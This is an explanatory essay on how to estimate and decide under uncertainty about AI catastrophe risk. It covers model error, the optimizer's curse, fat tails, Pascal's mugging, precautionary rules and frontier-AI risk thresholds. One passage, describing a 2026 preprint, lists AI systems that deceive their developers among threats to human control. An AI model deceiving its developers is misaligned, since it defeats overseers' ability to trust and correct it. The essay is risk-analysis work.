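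Safety arguments can fail in the same way. Physicists estimated that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had less than a two in a billion chance each year of creating "strange matter" that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored survivorship bias. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

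Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues point out that when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They add that the correction hardly matters for larger risks, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the argument is almost certainly sound, but an AI assessor can rarely assume so, and the correction can then be large in either direction. Suppose a model's risk estimate is 10% and there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 1%, the total is 7.3%, and if it is 50%, the total is 22%.

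Independent arguments reduce the problem. If the company in the first example had two such arguments, each with a separate 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000, and the total risk would fall from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. Two tests that rely on the same assumption about how the AI behaves would not have this effect.

### A narrow interval around an uncertain number

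In a June 2026 preprint, researchers put the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is surprisingly narrow for a question on which serious forecasters have differed by a factor of more than 100.

The researchers listed six threats, such as AI systems that deceive their developers. They gave each a starting probability, multiplied it by the chances that two or three barriers would fail, and added up the results. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each input from a range 1,000 times. Because the draws were independent, high values for some inputs were usually offset by low values for others, so the total varied little.

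Real errors are less likely to cancel out. Someone who underestimates one threat from AI will probably underestimate the others too. The result was 8.2% when the researchers set all six starting probabilities to the low ends of their ranges, and 17.9% when they set them to the high ends. Both figures are outside the 90% interval.

The preprint also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If all the barriers against a threat instead failed whenever the strongest one did, the preprint's central values would give a total of about 38%. The interval of 11.3% to 14.4% therefore reflects only the spread of the inputs within one model. An assessor who reports such an interval should also show the results under different models.

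### The optimizer's curse

Errors also cause trouble when an assessor compares options, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose a company has three AI designs that are equally dangerous, and its estimate for each is as likely to be too high as too low. If it picks the design with the lowest estimated harm, it will probably pick one whose risk it underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an option chosen because it looks best will, on average, turn out worse than estimated.

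With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error in the estimates. With 30 options it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, so comparing more options makes the chosen option's estimate less trustworthy. Real differences between the options reduce the problem. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best of three 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally gave 0.22 for that case, but published corrected figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007) after a reader pointed out a mistake in the simulation.

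The remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for options of that kind:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × typical value

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior variance measures how much the options really differ, and the error variance measures how noisy the estimate is. Suppose designs like these cause 100 expected deaths on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and the assessor's errors also have a standard deviation of 30. The variances are equal, so w is one half, and a design estimated to cause 40 deaths has a corrected estimate of 70.

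The correction can also change which option is best. Suppose the company has tested a second design less thoroughly, so its error variance is three times as large and w is one quarter. Its estimate of 30 deaths is lower than the first design's 40, but its corrected figure is 82.5, higher than the first design's 70.

The typical value is hard to find. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which helps to estimate it from the options as a group. This works well for 30 similar software designs, but AI catastrophes have few comparable cases. The typical value is then itself a judgement, and the assessor should show how the answer changes with it. Rankings of threats need the same caution, because in a list of 24 risks, those at the top are more likely than the rest to owe part of their position to error.

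### The St Petersburg game and fat tails

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), and the game has no maximum length, so the expected prize is infinite. Yet three-quarters of games pay $4 or less, and few people would give even $100 to play.

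The expected payout becomes finite if the prize has a limit. If the bank holds only 2⁴⁰ dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, the game is worth $41. Similarly, AI can kill at most about eight billion of the people now alive, so the expected number of deaths among them is always finite. There may be no such limit if the assessor also counts future generations.

Rare outcomes can dominate a finite total too. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme losses are common enough to dominate the expected loss, or even make it infinite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution:

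P(L > x) = (m / x)ᵏ

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a lower k means a fatter tail. For AI accidents that each cost at least $1 million:

| k | Average loss | Chance that an accident costs over $1 billion | Share of expected loss from such accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
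| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 | All of it |

Records of past accidents can be very misleading when the tail is fat. If k is 1.1 and an assessor has data on 50 accidents, there is an even chance that none of them cost more than about $49 million. But accidents that cost more than that account for about two-thirds of the expected loss.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that fat tails can result simply from not knowing enough. He considers a society that doesn't know how much its future consumption might vary. If changes in consumption followed a normal distribution with a known spread, extreme falls would be so improbable that the expected harm would be finite. But the society has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread could be larger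 than the estimate.

Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a fatter-tailed one called Student's t. If y is the fall in the logarithm of consumption, the probability of a very large fall shrinks only like a power of y, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to people who have lost almost everything grows exponentially with y. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the amount that society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the amount remains infinite for any finite number of them.

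Weitzman then sets a floor on consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. This makes the answer finite, but his "dismal theorem" shows that it grows without limit as the value placed on civilisation rises. If society values civilisation at 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is 1% of present consumption, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1%. Nobody knows which value is right, or whether either is high enough.

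Capping losses doesn't help, because the expected loss then depends on the cap the assessor chooses. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter k of 0.5 and a minimum of $1 million. If the assessor counts every loss above $1 trillion as $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $2 billion. If the cap is $100 trillion, the expected loss is about $20 billion.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes to which the theorem might apply. He considered climate change much more worrying than the others, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

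The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, and then in a longer draft, that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) distinguishes two ways in which extreme outcomes can matter. Under weak tail dominance, they have a large effect, but the answer approaches a fixed value as the assessor includes rarer events. Under strong tail dominance, it keeps changing. For example, planners might decide how far to build from an earthquake fault by considering the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. If the safe distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, tail dominance is strong and the planners have no right distance to choose.

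In Nordhaus's simplified version, collapses in consumption follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter k, and strong dominance requires society's aversion to risk to be greater than k + 1. He estimated k from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even the lower figure would require a risk aversion above 3.4, while Weitzman suggests that 2 is plausible.

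Nordhaus also questions the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. It implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even one in 10 to the power of a million. He adds that the theorem implies nothing about particular policies. If no available measure could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes may not affect the choice between measures.

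The record of national disasters is weak evidence about AI, because a country in crisis can trade with other countries and receive aid from them, but a global catastrophe may leave nobody able to help. Nordhaus himself mentions "robotic enslavement" as one reason to keep studying extreme events. His test is still useful, because an assessor can repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer outcomes and see whether the preferred decision keeps changing. If it does, a single figure for expected harm is misleading, since it depends mainly on where the assessor stopped.

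### Pascal's mugging and the devil's offers

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about someone who exploits expected-value reasoning. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers to use magic powers to reward his victim tomorrow in return for the victim's wallet today. However unlikely the victim thinks this is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it. If the victim gives the story a one in a trillion chance, the mugger promises a reward worth ten trillion wallets.

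One reply is that bigger promises are harder to believe. If making the promise ten times as large also makes it at least ten times less credible, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. This is a good answer to the mugger, but it doesn't solve the problem for natural or technological risks, because the number of people an asteroid would kill gives us no reason to doubt that the asteroid exists.

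Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty arises even without expected value theory. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of an extremely long life and will almost certainly die that night.

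Any theory of how to value such offers must have one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any certain good, however tiny the chance.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the gain can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Intransitivity:** each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

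The same choice arises with losses. Suppose a policy would certainly kill 1,000 people but would remove a one in 10²⁰ chance of losing 10²⁴ future lives. A reckless assessor who minimizes the expected number of lives lost would adopt it, because removing that chance saves 10,000 lives in expectation. A timid assessor can refuse, but must then sometimes also accept a risk of an enormous loss over a slightly higher risk of a vastly smaller one.

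The usual way to be timid is to put a limit on how good or bad things can be. Beckstead and Thomas object that a limit makes decisions depend on faraway events in strange ways. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies, the world might already be so close to the upper limit that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would have almost no value. A limit can also still favor long shots. In a world that seems nearly perfect, it could be better to help a few people on the remote chance that history was actually terrible than to help everyone alive.

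Recklessness also has serious problems. A reckless player would consider a ticket for a game like St Petersburg better than every prize it could produce, and so would regret any result. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas add that someone who thinks recklessness has even a small chance of being right, and who uses expected utility to weigh rival moral theories, will also act recklessly.

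### Following or ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that anyone who rejects it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's and may have to let events in ancient Egypt affect today's decisions. If value has a limit, for instance, someone choosing between a safe option and a long shot might first need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since that affects how close the world is to the limit. *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, a later paper by Wilkinson, defends this argument against objections from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must often rank options differently from how they know they would if they learned more.

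These are good reasons to doubt that any simple rule against long shots will work, but they don't remove the drawbacks of recklessness. Christian Tarsney takes a position between the two. According to a summary of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, rejecting fanaticism in general can lead someone to make a series of swaps, each of which they prefer, and end up with an option they consider worse than the first. He suggests that sceptics should instead consider it permissible either to take the long shot or to refuse it.

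Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. He named this approach Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter in 1714. Without it, people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor in the St Petersburg game or when they meet Pascal's mugger. Discounting also fits how people live, since nobody can take precautions against every imaginable accident.

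The rule needs a threshold, and any threshold creates problems. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an assessor divides this into 1,000 detailed scenarios with a one in 100,000 chance each. Under Buffon's threshold, the assessor would ignore every scenario and conclude there was no risk.

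Beckstead and Thomas consider a version that avoids this problem by grouping outcomes by how good or bad they are, so the 1,000 equally bad scenarios count as a single 1% risk. But this version still gives absurd results near the threshold. If the probability of creating 10⁸⁰ lives were just below the threshold and the probability of creating one life were just above it, the first chance would count as no better than the second.

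Many small risks can also add up. If 10,000 companies each impose an independent one in 100,000 risk of a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.5%, but each company could ignore its own share. A regulator using Monton's rule would have to apply it to the total risk.

### Cluelessness about the effects of an action

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about our arguments doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but they answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out.

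The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness, and thinks they pose little problem for expected value reasoning. She is more worried about complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, distributing bed nets saves children from malaria, but it also changes the size of future populations, and it is hard to tell whether the long-run effects are good or bad.

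Many AI policies could either reduce or increase risk. A pause in AI development could give safety researchers more time, but it could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose the evidence is consistent with anything from a two-percentage-point fall in the probability of extinction to a one-point rise. With eight billion people alive, the pause could prevent as many as 160 million expected deaths or cause as many as 80 million. The midpoint of that range is 40 million expected deaths prevented, but an assessor who relies on it assumes that the evidence favours both ends equally.

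Cluelessness is a serious objection to comparing policies that could either reduce or increase harm. It doesn't show that the original risk is small, and it doesn't favor inaction, whose long-term effects are just as hard to predict. The objection is weaker for measures with few plausible ways of causing great harm, such as requiring companies to report accidents.

### How much of the future is at stake?

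Expected harm can become extremely large if the assessor counts everyone who would live in the future. Bostrom has used an estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. If that is correct, lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such calculations usually ignore the risks that humanity will face later. In the simplest version of his model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century has the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

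V = v × (1 − r) / r

With a 20% risk each century, this is only four centuries' worth of value. If people eliminated this century's risk completely, they would gain one more century on average, because the same danger would return in the next. The gain from reducing this century's risk therefore depends heavily on what happens afterwards:

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Gain from halving this century's risk |
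|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5 centuries |
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 centuries |
| 20% | 1% | 10 centuries |
| 20% | 0.01% | 1,000 centuries |

In the first two rows, halving a 20% risk is worth no more than halving a 1% risk, because a higher risk also shortens the expected future. The gain becomes enormous only if humanity faces great danger now but will later be very safe. Some people expect this because they think humans will settle other planets or well-designed AI will protect them. Thorstad doubts that the arguments for such a large and lasting fall in risk are strong enough.

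In the model, every century has equal value. If the population grew enormously, later centuries would matter more and the gain could be much larger. But the assessor would have to defend the assumption of such growth, so it would be a mistake to treat astronomical stakes as established fact.

### Which objections matter at 1–10%?

Many estimates of AI risk are far too high for objections about tiny probabilities to apply. In Wave 9, the median expert gave AI a 2% to 10% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, depending on the speed of progress. In the adversarial collaboration, even the sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe was 0.12%, which is 12 times Buffon's threshold. People who would ignore Pascal's mugger can still take risks of this size seriously, just as they would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

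Risks of this size also matter without astronomical stakes. A 5% chance of killing everyone alive means 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A government that reduced that chance by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. Thorstad's argument would change the estimate of what else was at stake but wouldn't reduce this figure.

The objections apply again when the risk is large but an action has only a tiny chance of preventing it. Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. It would save an expected 0.008 lives among people now alive, so if it costs more than that benefit is worth, only the value of future generations could justify it. The donor would then have to answer the objections from both Thorstad and the critics of recklessness. But if a million people could each lower the probability by one in 100 million,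 together they would lower it by one percentage point. It makes sense to judge a joint effort like that as a whole.

Model error, the optimizer's curse and cluelessness apply to a 5% risk as much as to a tiny one. Fat tails can also matter for a 5% risk if "catastrophe" covers everything from a million deaths to extinction. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and one in 100 such catastrophes kills all eight billion people while the rest kill a million each. The expected number of deaths is about 4 million, and about 99% of it comes from extinction, which has a probability of only one in 2,000. An assessor who reports the 5% should therefore also report the one-in-2,000 probability and check it especially carefully for errors.

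## Choosing what to do with an uncertain estimate

Even after correcting for errors, an assessor may have a range of probabilities instead of one number, and somebody still has to decide whether to act. Suppose a regulator could require outside testing before a company releases an AI system. Without testing, an accident that does 1,000 units of damage has probability p. Testing would halve that probability and cost 5 units.

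### The break-even probability

Testing removes half of an expected loss of 1,000p, so its net benefit is 500p − 5. This is zero when p is 1%.

| Probability of the accident | Expected loss without testing | Expected loss with testing, including its cost | Net benefit of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 55 | 45 |

As with the estimates of extinction risk, disagreement affects the decision only if credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as 0.1% and 10% do. Two experts who put the risk at 2% and 20% respectively should both support testing, and two who put it at 0.01% and 0.5% should both oppose it.

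Even then, one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. Requiring testing when the risk is 0.1% wastes 4.5 units, while skipping it when the risk is 10% loses 45 units. A regulator who is sure that one of these estimates is right should require testing if the 10% estimate has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being correct. When the true risk is close to 1%, either mistake causes only a small loss, such as one unit if the regulator skips testing and the risk is 1.2%.

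The break-even point also depends on how well the measure works:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

If testing removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even point would be 5%. If it had an even chance of halving the risk or doing nothing, the break-even point would be 2%. People argue much more about the probability of disaster than about whether a safety measure works, but an error in either has the same effect on this calculation.

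### Planning for the worst credible probability

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball at random. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. People seem to dislike ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probabilities are right.

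In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits these choices, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker starts with a set of probabilities instead of one, finds each option's lowest expected utility across that set, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. In the urn, the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two-thirds, so the rule picks a bet on red, which has a known one-third chance of winning, over a bet on black, which may have no chance.

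If the regulator considers every probability from 0.1% to 10% credible, the worst expected loss is 100 without testing and 55 with it. A regulator who follows maxmin therefore requires testing, and would require it whenever the highest credible probability was above 1%.

The main objection to maxmin is that one alarming estimate can determine the decision, however few people believe it. If 99 experts put the risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 1.1%, maxmin requires the regulator to pay 5 units for testing. Averaging the experts' estimates gives a risk of 0.11%, at which testing would save only 0.55 units in expectation. Defenders of maxmin reply that the set should contain only credible probabilities. But then the decision depends on whether the regulator considers the 1.1% estimate credible, and maxmin doesn't specify how to judge that.

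People who follow maxmin may also pay to avoid learning something. Suppose they have to choose between betting on "black or yellow" and betting on "red or yellow". They prefer the first, which has a two-thirds chance of winning. But if they learn before choosing that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds, and the chance of red anywhere from one-third to one, so they will switch to the second bet. Knowing this in advance, they would rather not be told. This makes maxmin an awkward rule for regulators, who ought to welcome free evidence.

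### Minimising the largest regret

Leonard Savage, whose axioms support expected utility, also discussed a rule based on regret, the gap between an option's result and that of the best available option. A regulator who follows this rule, called minimax regret, picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

With a range from 0.1% to 10%, the regulator's regret could reach 4.5 units if it requires testing and 45 if it skips testing, so it requires testing. When these are the only two options, minimizing the largest possible regret leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the range, here 5.05%. If the range is 0.1% to 1.5%, the midpoint is 0.8% and the regulator skips testing, although someone following maxmin would require it.

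The usual objection is that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the decision. Suppose the regulator could also ban the system, which would cost 9 units and remove the risk completely:

| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 1.5% | Largest regret without the ban as an option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 1 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Testing | 5.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
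| Ban | 9 | 9 | – | 8 |

Adding a ban to the list of options changes the best choice from no testing to testing, even though the regulator has learned nothing about the risk. A lobbyist could therefore change the outcome just by proposing an extreme option.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Maxmin and minimax regret apply when people don't know the probability. Lara Buchak's rule allows extra caution even when they do. For a prospect with two possible outcomes, its value is:

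value = worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here q is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(q) = q², the person gives less weight to the better outcome. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 is then worth −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000 = −19.9, rather than −10.

| Probability of the accident | Risk-weighted loss without testing | Risk-weighted loss with testing |
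|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| 10% | 190 | 102.5 |

With squared weights, the break-even point falls to about 0.5%, so testing is clearly worthwhile at 1% but still not at 0.1%.

The most practical objection to Buchak's rule is that unrelated dangers affect the answer. Suppose the country also faces a separate 50% chance of losing 10,000 units in a recession. If the regulator applies the rule to both risks together, the 1% chance of an accident counts for about 15 units instead of 19.9. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2017 that, once people include all the other uncertainty in their lives, the rule gives nearly the same answers as expected utility. A regulator that applied the rule to AI accidents alone would have to explain why it left out the other risks.

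It is also unclear whose attitude to risk a government should use. Buchak argues that people who choose for others should, by default, adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A patient waiting for a drug that AI might discover could object that such caution may delay it.

The rules give different conditions for requiring testing:

| Rule | Require testing if |
|---|---|
| Expected harm | the average probability, weighted by credibility, is above 1% |
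| Maxmin | the highest credible probability is above 1% |
| Minimax regret, with two options | the midpoint of the credible range is above 1% |
| Buchak's rule, with squared weights | the probability is above about 0.5% |

All four rules lead to testing if every credible estimate is above 1%, and to not testing if every one is below 0.5%. A regulator should check whether the rules lead to different decisions before trying to determine which rule is correct.

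### The precautionary principle

Governments and campaigners often appeal to the precautionary principle instead of a formal rule, but they mean different things by it. The weakest well-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this version, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A regulator can accept this and still calculate expected harm, since the calculation doesn't require certainty and the term "cost-effective" allows the break-even test.

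The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The company would have to show that its system was safe enough to release without testing. It might be unable to do so even if the real risk was 0.1%, and the regulator would then require testing that costs ten times as much as it saves in expectation. Vredenburgh roughly states the precautionary principle as saying that decision-makers should avoid any policy with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. If "suitable" meant 1%, they would have to reject a system with a 10% risk even if it was tested, because testing would only reduce the risk to 5%.

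The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, including precautions. Suppose the AI system would help detect epidemics, so delaying it for testing brings a 0.2% chance of a separate loss of 1,000 units. If any possible loss of that size is enough to forbid an action, the regulator may neither release the system untested nor delay it. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they apply the principle only to the dangers they have in mind. When the regulator calculates expected harm, the delay adds an expected loss of 2 units to testing and raises the break-even point from 1% to 1.4%.

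Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to cases where decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. The second condition might hold for a slightly better chatbot, but not for an AI system that could cure cancer. Daniel Steel argues that regulators should demand the same standard of evidence for the dangers of a precaution as for those of the activity it restricts. Speculation that testing could lead to a missed epidemic would then not block the testing if the evidence for an accident was much stronger. Sunstein also accepts special precautions against catastrophes when nobody can assign probabilities, provided governments consider what those precautions cost.

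These replies answer the charge that the principle leads to paralysis, but they also make the principle more like ordinary weighing of risks. To apply Steel's standard, for instance, the regulator has to judge how good the evidence is for each danger, which is most of what estimating its probability requires.

The principle also works poorly when many small risks add up, as does Monton's rule for ignoring tiny probabilities. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Thoma, gives the example of repeated decisions to release a slightly better AI system. If 100 systems each carry an independent 0.05% risk, none would reach a 1% limit, yet the chance of at least one accident is about 4.9%. The principle therefore permits each release but forbids the series, and it doesn't specify which the regulator should judge. Vredenburgh expects politicians to prefer judging each release separately, given how they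 have handled climate change.

Expected harm gives a more consistent answer here because expected losses add. Testing one of these systems costs 5 units and reduces expected losses by 0.25, while testing all 100 costs 500 and reduces them by 25, so testing isn't worth its cost in either case. The answer changes only if a shared measure is available. For example, a single testing centre that cost 5 units and halved the risk of all 100 systems would be worth building, although no individual release would justify it. The regulator should therefore consider all the decisions that a measure would affect.

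### Waiting for better evidence

A regulator who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% could commission a study before deciding whether to require testing. If the regulator requires testing immediately, the expected loss is 30.25 units. If an instant and perfectly reliable study revealed the true risk first, the regulator would skip testing half the time, and the expected loss would be 28 units. The information is therefore worth 2.25 units, and the regulator should not pay more than that for it.

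Information has value here only if it could change the decision. A study that narrowed the estimate from 5–20% to 8–12% would be worth nothing to this regulator, who would require testing anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of conditional trees instead measures how much an answer changes people's beliefs. An answer can change beliefs considerably without moving anyone's estimate across a break-even point.

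Real studies take time, and the accident could happen meanwhile. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over ten years, testing halves it for as long as the requirement is in force, and the cost is 0.5 units a year. A reliable study would take two years. These are the net benefits:

| Strategy | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require testing now and keep it | −4.5 | 45 | 20.25 |
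| Wait for the study, then decide | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| Require testing now and drop it if the study is reassuring | −0.9 | 45 | 22.05 |

Waiting would beat a permanent requirement only if the study took less than a year. The best strategy is to act first and reconsider later, as long as the requirement is easy to repeal. If testing meant building an expensive laboratory, or if agencies rarely gave up powers, waiting would look better.

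Irreversibility can be a reason for or against restricting AI. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people have a reason to avoid steps they can't undo if they might learn more later. This is a strong argument for delaying the publication of a powerful model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because the company can't recall them. It is also an argument against a measure that would permanently destroy an industry.

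For some dangers, waiting would produce the evidence too late. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that other high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, and that irreversible or global harms would leave no chance to do this. Vredenburgh raises a moral objection to one form of waiting, in which a regulator who thinks only an accident would build support for a ban deliberately keeps the rules lax until one happens. On some moral views, this would use the victims merely as a means of protecting other people.

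Governments can also pass laws that produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as one such law. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. Such a law can be worth passing even if it prevents no accidents directly, provided later decisions depend on the evidence it produces.

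### Risk thresholds

Calculating a break-even point for every release would be slow, and a company could adjust its figures to get the answer it wanted. Regulators in many industries instead decide in advance how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed doing the same for the most advanced AI systems. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might forbid a release that raises the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

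Koessler and colleagues distinguish this from two other kinds of limit. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer study. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. AI companies mostly rely on these because they can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate its risk.

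Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a threat model and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform these decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

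Their examples from other industries show how strict such limits can be. For American aircraft, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between limits like these, many industries require the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the regulator in the example would require testing once the risk reached about 0.33%, instead of 1%.

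The Dutch nuclear industry is even more cautious about large accidents. The limit on the probability of an accident that kills ten people is one in 100,000 a year, but for 1,000 deaths it is one in a billion. An accident that is 100 times as deadly must be 10,000 times less likely, so the limit on expected deaths is 100 times stricter. This rule gives more weight to deaths in large accidents, and anyone who thinks every death should count equally would object to it.

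Regulators disagree on how strict to be. The annual probability they accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion for certain installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits. Copying may work badly for AI because its benefits could be unlike those of any other industry.

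Thresholds also give companies an incentive to report low risks. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or that separate assessors estimate each step of a threat model so that no single assessor can easily skew the overall estimate. The baseline also matters, because if companies count only the risk they add to what competitors' models already pose, each can justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others.

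Companies have been slow to state how much risk they accept. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in 2025 on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

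### A threshold based on expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) tries to put companies' different limits on a common scale. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it proposes basing the limits on expected harm. It calculates the harm that AI adds in the same way as the ransomware model, then multiplies it by a number that depends on how the company releases the AI model. The number is 1 for general public access, lower for restricted access, and can be higher if the company publishes the weights.

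One analysis of cybercrime started from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

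The comparison with $1 billion is less informative than it looks. Anterola and colleagues took that amount from SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident, but their own figure is an annual total. About 73% of that total comes from phishing and other common crimes, each far too small to count as a catastrophe. They also set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero. They chose many of the inputs themselves, including the effect of each kind of release, and present the results as an illustration. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a limit.

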